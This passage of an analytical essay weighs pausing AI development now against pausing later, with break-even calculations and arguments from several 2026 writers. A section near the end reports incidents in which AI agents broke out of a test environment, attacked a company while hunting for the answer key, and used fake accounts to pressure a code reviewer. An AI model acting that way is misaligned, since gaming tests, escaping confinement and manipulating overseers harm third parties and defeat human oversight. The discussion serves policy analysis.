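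The team could move AI labour from the finished lines of work to the unfinished one. But in this example AI speeds up conceptual work only a little, and that work is hard to divide among many workers. If each line of work had to wait for the results of the one before, the work would take 5 years in total. People planning a hold should therefore find out early which part will take longest, and could start it before the hold begins. Cotra similarly recommended, for defences against misuse of AI, that people specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI to do later.

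### Better management or a longer hold?

Kwa thinks that who runs a hold matters more than how long it lasts. If a government imposed a pause late in AI development, he would prefer one year under Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, to three years under the average head of an AI company. He expects safety research to go more than 10 times as fast under good management as under bad management, whereas he thinks making a pause 10 times longer would take immense political will. A good manager would choose AI systems with the right level of risk, interpret ambiguous evidence about their safety well and develop the capabilities that add speed without adding danger.

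His preference for the one-year hold only requires the better manager to get research done more than three times as fast. The tenfold figure is his guess, and he listed ways he could be wrong. For example, checking might be so hard that people have to do the safety research themselves, or company heads might manage safety research well because of their experience with capabilities research.

Another participant in the discussion replied that if a hold of fixed length began once AI could help with alignment research, everyone would die immediately after it ended. On that view, the hold only delays those deaths, and a three-year hold is worth exactly three times as much as a one-year hold, whoever is in charge.

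Whether a better manager or a longer hold matters more depends on how much research alignment needs. Suppose a good manager speeds up research 50-fold and an average one speeds it up 5-fold. The good manager's one-year hold produces 50 research-years, and the average manager's three-year hold produces 15. If alignment needs 25 research-years, only the good manager finishes. If it needs 125, neither does, but the longer hold at least gives people two more years to live or to find another solution.

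The participant was objecting to a hold that ends on a set date. If the hold lasts until the research is finished, poor management only delays it. But this works only if the hold can last that long, and Kwa doubts that the world could pause indefinitely.

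## Is it better to hold capabilities now or to wait for better AI assistants?

If a hold can't last indefinitely, governments and developers have to decide when to use it. During a hold today, alignment researchers would get only modest help from AI. They would have much better assistants during a later hold, but that hold might never happen, and by then the assistants might be dangerous.

### The break-even point

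Suppose developers could either hold capabilities for three years starting now, while AI makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast, or wait and hold for one year once AI makes it 10 times as fast. Holding now would produce 4.5 research-years, and the later hold would produce 10. But if the later hold has only a probability $p$ of happening, it would produce $10p$ research-years on average, so waiting is better only if $p$ is above 45%.

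For other lengths $T$ and speedups $m$, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{T_{\text{now}}\, m_{\text{now}}}{T_{\text{later}}\, m_{\text{later}}}.$$

With the same lengths of three years and one year, it moves with the speedups as follows:

| Speedup now | Later speedup 2 | Later speedup 5 | Later speedup 10 | Later speedup 20 | Later speedup 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never | 90% | 45% | 23% | 11% |
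| 2 | Never | Never | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | Never | Never | 90% | 45% | 23% |

"Never" means that holding now yields more even if the later hold is certain to happen. Both speedups are uncertain. METR estimates AI's contribution at Anthropic at about 1.7 times, and three years of work on better tools could raise it well above that. If the remaining problems were mostly conceptual, the later speedup might be only 2 times, since Africa guessed that AI speeds up formalisation by that much.

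The example leaves out research done outside the hold, which is reasonable as a first step because developers who hold now will still go through the stage of better assistants afterwards. A bigger simplification is assuming that the hold now is certain. If it had only a 10% chance, waiting would be better whenever the later hold had a chance above 4.5%. The choice therefore depends on how likely a later hold is compared with one now, and how much each would yield.

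### The case for waiting

The most detailed plan for a late hold is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A. It is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its position is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the US and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

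Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments together raise a ceiling on capabilities until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of top human experts. AI systems at that level then do alignment research inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. People first use them to build AI they can trust more, and only then hand over most of the research. Alexander expects this to supply "tens of billions of researcher-years". He allows about ten years for the work, although superintelligence arrives in the scenario after about five.

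Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gave his reasons in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thought a decade of research by humans alone would probably not solve alignment. He found it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could solve it in a few years.

That workforce would do 100 billion years of labour every year, but progress would speed up far less. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents and a field of 1,000 people today, the workforce's greater speed would multiply progress by 10 and its greater size by about 63, or about 630 times in total. Three years would then yield about 1,900 years of progress at today's pace. Another Plan A co-author has written that alignment might need hundreds to thousands of years of human-speed progress to avoid the worst outcomes, so the two judgements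 are consistent, though they come from the same team.

If alignment needs 1,000 research-years, a hold at 1.5 times the normal research speed would have to last almost 670 years. The average yield of a hold is then a poor guide, because 4.5 research-years would bring success no meaningfully closer. If alignment needs only 25 research-years, the low end of another writer's range, 4.5 is a sizeable fraction of the total and a 17-year hold could provide all of it. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have more reason to wait for strong assistants, unless they think that nobody can use such assistants safely.

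Another argument for waiting is that later research may be more relevant to the dangerous systems. The estimate of hundreds to thousands of years came with the hypothetical example of a long hold before the invention of the transformer, after which researchers would have had to throw out much of what they learned. If only half of what people learn about today's systems applies to the dangerous ones, the three-year hold is worth 2.25 research-years and the break-even probability falls to 23%. Less research would probably be lost now than before the transformer, since today's models may be similar to the dangerous ones, but one new approach to training could change that.

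The same author thinks that holding too early can do harm by using up the political will for a hold, letting rivals catch up, and giving the world time to build more chips. Kokotajlo explained that if an agreement collapsed, developers might race ahead with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when the agreement began. Any long hold would have this problem, including the one in Plan A, so Plan A requires governments to be able to destroy new data centres if the deal fails.

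The author also gave personal guesses at the odds of a great future: 95% with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that makes no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. By these guesses, bad management would lower the odds by 45 points, but even a badly managed slowdown would raise them by 30 points compared with no slowdown. The crude slowdown isn't the same as an early hold, though.

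Plan A puts the chance of this hold or something similar at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. In an online discussion, a researcher wrote that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but that it seemed unlikely to happen.

Plan A's hold has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, far below the 45% break-even chance for a one-year hold, but it would last much longer. Ten years at 10 times the speed would yield 100 research-years, which lowers the break-even chance to 4.5%. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. If that risk is constant over time and any such failure ends the hold, a planned ten-year hold would last 7.2 years on average and yield 72 research-years. Multiplying by the 5% to 20% chance that the hold happens gives 3.6 to 14 research-years, compared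 with 4.5 for a three-year hold that is certain to start now and to last.

The same danger makes very long holds less attractive than they sound. A planned fifty-year hold would last only about 14 years on average, roughly twice as long as a planned ten-year one. As a warning, Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the US and Russia, which lapsed after a few decades. Since most of a long hold may never take place, doing more research in each year matters a lot.

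### The case for holding now

People who want to hold now mostly argue that a later hold is less likely than it seems, or would be shorter. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies risks from AI, replied to four common reasons for waiting in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026):

- **Better AI will help with safety research during the hold.** Grace replies that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment. Stopping takes a while, and AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.
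- **People will only accept a few months of holding, so they should save them.** She thinks that a first hold would make a second much more likely, because it would show that holding is possible and leave the machinery in place.
- **The public will turn against safety work if an early hold turns out to have been unnecessary.** She expects the reverse, because many people already dislike AI but feel powerless to affect it.
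- **Today's models aren't dangerous.** Some seem somewhat dangerous to her, and waiting until everyone is sure would be far too late to start.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives more reasons to expect that holding at human level would be harder than holding now. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to continue. A developer with a lead would also face a certain loss if it stopped and an uncertain catastrophe if it continued, and Dickens expects this pressure to distort its judgement in favour of continuing.

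His argument that matters most for the research yield is that an AI good enough to speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, and probably by more. If one person with a good model can do a project that once needed a team of specialists, secret projects become harder to catch. A later hold could then be shorter as well as less likely. In the example, a later hold of six months instead of a year would yield 5 research-years, and the break-even probability would rise from 45% to 90%.

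Plan A offers a partial answer. According to Alexander, it estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. One author still puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20%. Some readers doubted that chips would remain the constraint. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware.

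The newsletter post *Stop AI Now* (2026) reduces the case against waiting to three conditions. People have to know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and until then prevent anyone from disabling the means of stopping. The post isn't optimistic about any of them. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 77% for their joint probability to reach the 45% in the example. They are probably related, since people who see the danger clearly will find it easier to agree to stop, so the requirement may be somewhat lower.

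There may not be much time to stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimated how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that this will take less than a year and a 50% chance that it will take less than four. On those odds, if governments began to negotiate only at the first point and needed two years, the chance that they would finish too late is between 25% and 50%.

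Readers of Grace's post disagreed about how quickly governments could act. One expected governments to go through several rounds of negotiation and then agree on a hold starting two years later. Another thought the US could achieve about 80% of a proper hold by telling the largest companies to stop, and pointed to the government's recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model. But those controls restricted the use of a model and didn't stop research. Readers noted that limits on release alone would also reduce the safety research that outsiders can do on new models, which makes them a poor substitute for a hold.

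Dickens concedes two points that make the choice between holding now and holding later less sharp. Widespread job losses could make a hold at human level much more popular, perhaps by enough to outweigh the money at stake. Winning political support for a hold and working out how to run it might also take so long that the earliest possible hold would be at human level.

Some readers also doubted Grace's claim that one hold would lead to another. One was about 50-50 on whether an early hold would make a later one more or less likely, because a hold that did little to reduce immediate risk might let China catch up and discredit the idea. Another pointed to the pandemic, after which people knew more about how to respond but some were less willing to cooperate. A third complained that Grace hadn't said what a hold now would consist of. The terms would affect how much alignment research got done,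 because researchers would keep their AI assistants under a ban on large training runs but lose them if data centres were shut down.

### Does AI become dangerous before it becomes useful?

Waiting makes sense only if AI can speed up alignment research a lot while it is still safe enough to use. Kwa assumes it can in the estimates in the previous section, where his least capable system makes research 10 times as fast at a yearly risk of 0.2%. In the discussion under his post, he listed the possibility that AI poses significant risk before it speeds up research much, and wrote that current evidence had mostly ruled it out.

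A critic replied that this was in fact their best guess about what would happen. Current systems aren't dangerous, but the critic thought this showed nothing about a system that could make research on aligning superintelligence even twice as fast. Such research might require the same abilities that make an AI dangerous.

Kwa answered that AI was improving faster at skills that research needs, such as software engineering and mathematics, than it was getting worse in its behaviour or better at covert sabotage. Its bad behaviour and its skill at sabotage would both have to jump suddenly for AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of research. He also saw no established trend of models becoming more misaligned as they become more capable. He admitted the picture was unclear, because tests of alignment are poor and developers might switch any year to models whose reasoning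 people can't read. He would change his mind if AI's research taste stopped improving while its bad behaviour became more frequent or more extreme.

The exchange took place before the incidents of summer 2026, which are relevant to that last condition. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of their test environment, and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the agents were looking for the answer key, and that developers had already seen each element of this behaviour separately but the incident combined them in one real event. METR (2026) reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. In another case, Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts to pressure the person deciding whether to accept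 its code.

This is more extreme than the test-gaming that researchers had seen before, so it counts against Kwa's view that misbehaviour was growing slowly. But it is weaker evidence for the critic's view than it may appear. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) quotes commentators who think the incidents were "more akin to addiction" than a sign of deep misalignment. On that reading, training had left the agents fixated on scores, which they pursued by any means available. An assistant like that could ruin an experiment, or attack a company, but it wouldn't necessarily be secretly working towards a goal of its own. The distinction affects how far people could rely on it, because researchers can confine and monitor an agent that cheats openly, whereas one that hides its aims might behave well until it no longer had to.

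METR's estimate for Anthropic seems to contradict the critic's prediction, since it suggests that AI can nearly double the speed of research without a catastrophe. But the critic meant research on superintelligence, and the estimate is about AI research in general, so the prediction is still untested. Kwa's other condition, that research taste stops improving, is also unresolved. Kirgis's agents showed poor judgement about when to abandon an approach, but nobody has tracked this over several generations of models with a good test.

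So far, AI has become moderately useful and started to cause real incidents at about the same time. A stage where AI is both useful and safe is still possible, but probably only with tight restrictions on what agents can do. These restrictions slow research, because agents that can't reach the internet, and whose work people must check, need more human time. If a system that could speed up research 10 times without restrictions managed only 5 times with them, the break-even probability for waiting would rise from 45% to 90%. If the critic is right that nobody can safely use an AI that does more than double the pace, waiting never breaks even in the table.

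### What a delay costs

In a separate essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI labour does not remove the need for capability restraint. Even if AI does most or all of the alignment research, the time it has at each stage before developers build the next one still matters. In the product formula, a large speedup makes each year of a hold more valuable, so it is a reason to want more time.

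Carlsmith also argues that delay would postpone the benefits of a safe superintelligence, such as preventing deaths from disease, even if every country takes part and the hold works perfectly. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile to someone who cares most about the long-term survival of civilisation if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares only about people alive now, the reduction must be at least 1 percentage point. Nick Bostrom, whom Carlsmith discusses, takes the second perspective and concludes that people should accept a delay of a few years at most.

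Carlsmith thinks that alignment research could easily beat this threshold for several years, though maybe not for decades. Gan's calculation, in which each year of a pause removes less risk than the last, gives a rough idea of when research might stop beating it. On the same assumptions, the fifth year would remove about 1.4 percentage points of risk, the sixth 0.5 and the seventh 0.2. The pause would therefore end after five years if the threshold were the 0.75% death rate, and after seven if it were 0.1%. Both results depend on Gan's unmeasured figure for how productive safety research is, and slower research would make both pauses longer. At a 1.5-times speedup, each year of a hold now would reduce the risk less than a year with better assistants, but would still be worthwhile if the starting risk were high.

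Carlsmith thinks the danger of an engineered pandemic could rise considerably as AI gives more people the necessary skills. He counts this as an argument for holding earlier, because a hold at a higher level of capability would expose people to more dangerous tools throughout. But he notes that AI could also lower background risks during the hold, for example by improving defences against disease.

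He is less sure that restraint would work in practice. Countries might cheat or refuse to join, and a badly designed hold could cause a backlash or concentrate control over AI in too few hands. But he thinks people give up on restraint too easily, partly because they assume that every country would rather race whatever its rivals do. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race too. But if it is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, so you would probably do better to go slowly as well. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so confidently predicting that a later hold will fail can help make it fail.

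### Holding more than once

The 45% in the first example is based on the assumption that developers hold either now or later, but they could do both. Let $p$ be the chance of the later hold if they don't hold now, and $p'$ the chance if they do. Holding now yields $4.5 + 10p'$ research-years on average, and waiting yields $10p$. Waiting yields more on average only if holding now lowers the chance of the later hold by more than 45 percentage points.

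If Grace is right that a first hold makes a second more likely, holding now is better on both counts. If the effect is equally likely to go either way, as the 50-50 reader thought, holding now is still better by about 4.5 research-years. Waiting is better only if holding now greatly reduces the chance of a later hold, and if that chance was only 20% to begin with, it couldn't fall by the 45 points needed.

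The result is much less secure if the later hold is long. If that hold would yield 100 research-years, as ten years with research at 10 times the normal speed would, an early hold that lowers its chance by 5 percentage points loses more expected research time than it gains. This explains much of the disagreement. People who expect at best a few months of holding late in the race should want to hold now, and people who think a decade-long agreement is within reach have reason to avoid anything that might spoil it. AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, isn't certain of the plan's timing either. In the discussion of the announcement, one of its members said that a longer and more complete shutdown, which they call Plan S, "might even be better".

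A longer shutdown would depend less on AI if people used the time to raise their own abilities. One participant in that discussion wanted decades to develop ways to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on alignment. The reply was that raising most people's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years, longer than many agreements last. Carlsmith, who doubts that such long bans would last, thinks the main purpose of a hold is alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

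He favours a hold that sets limits at every new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which the race resumes. Developers could move up once they met the safety standard for the next level. They would use whatever assistants were available at each level, and could stay longer where research was productive or the next step looked dangerous. Starting this arrangement soon would give up little of the later speedup, because developers would still reach the better assistants, only more slowly.
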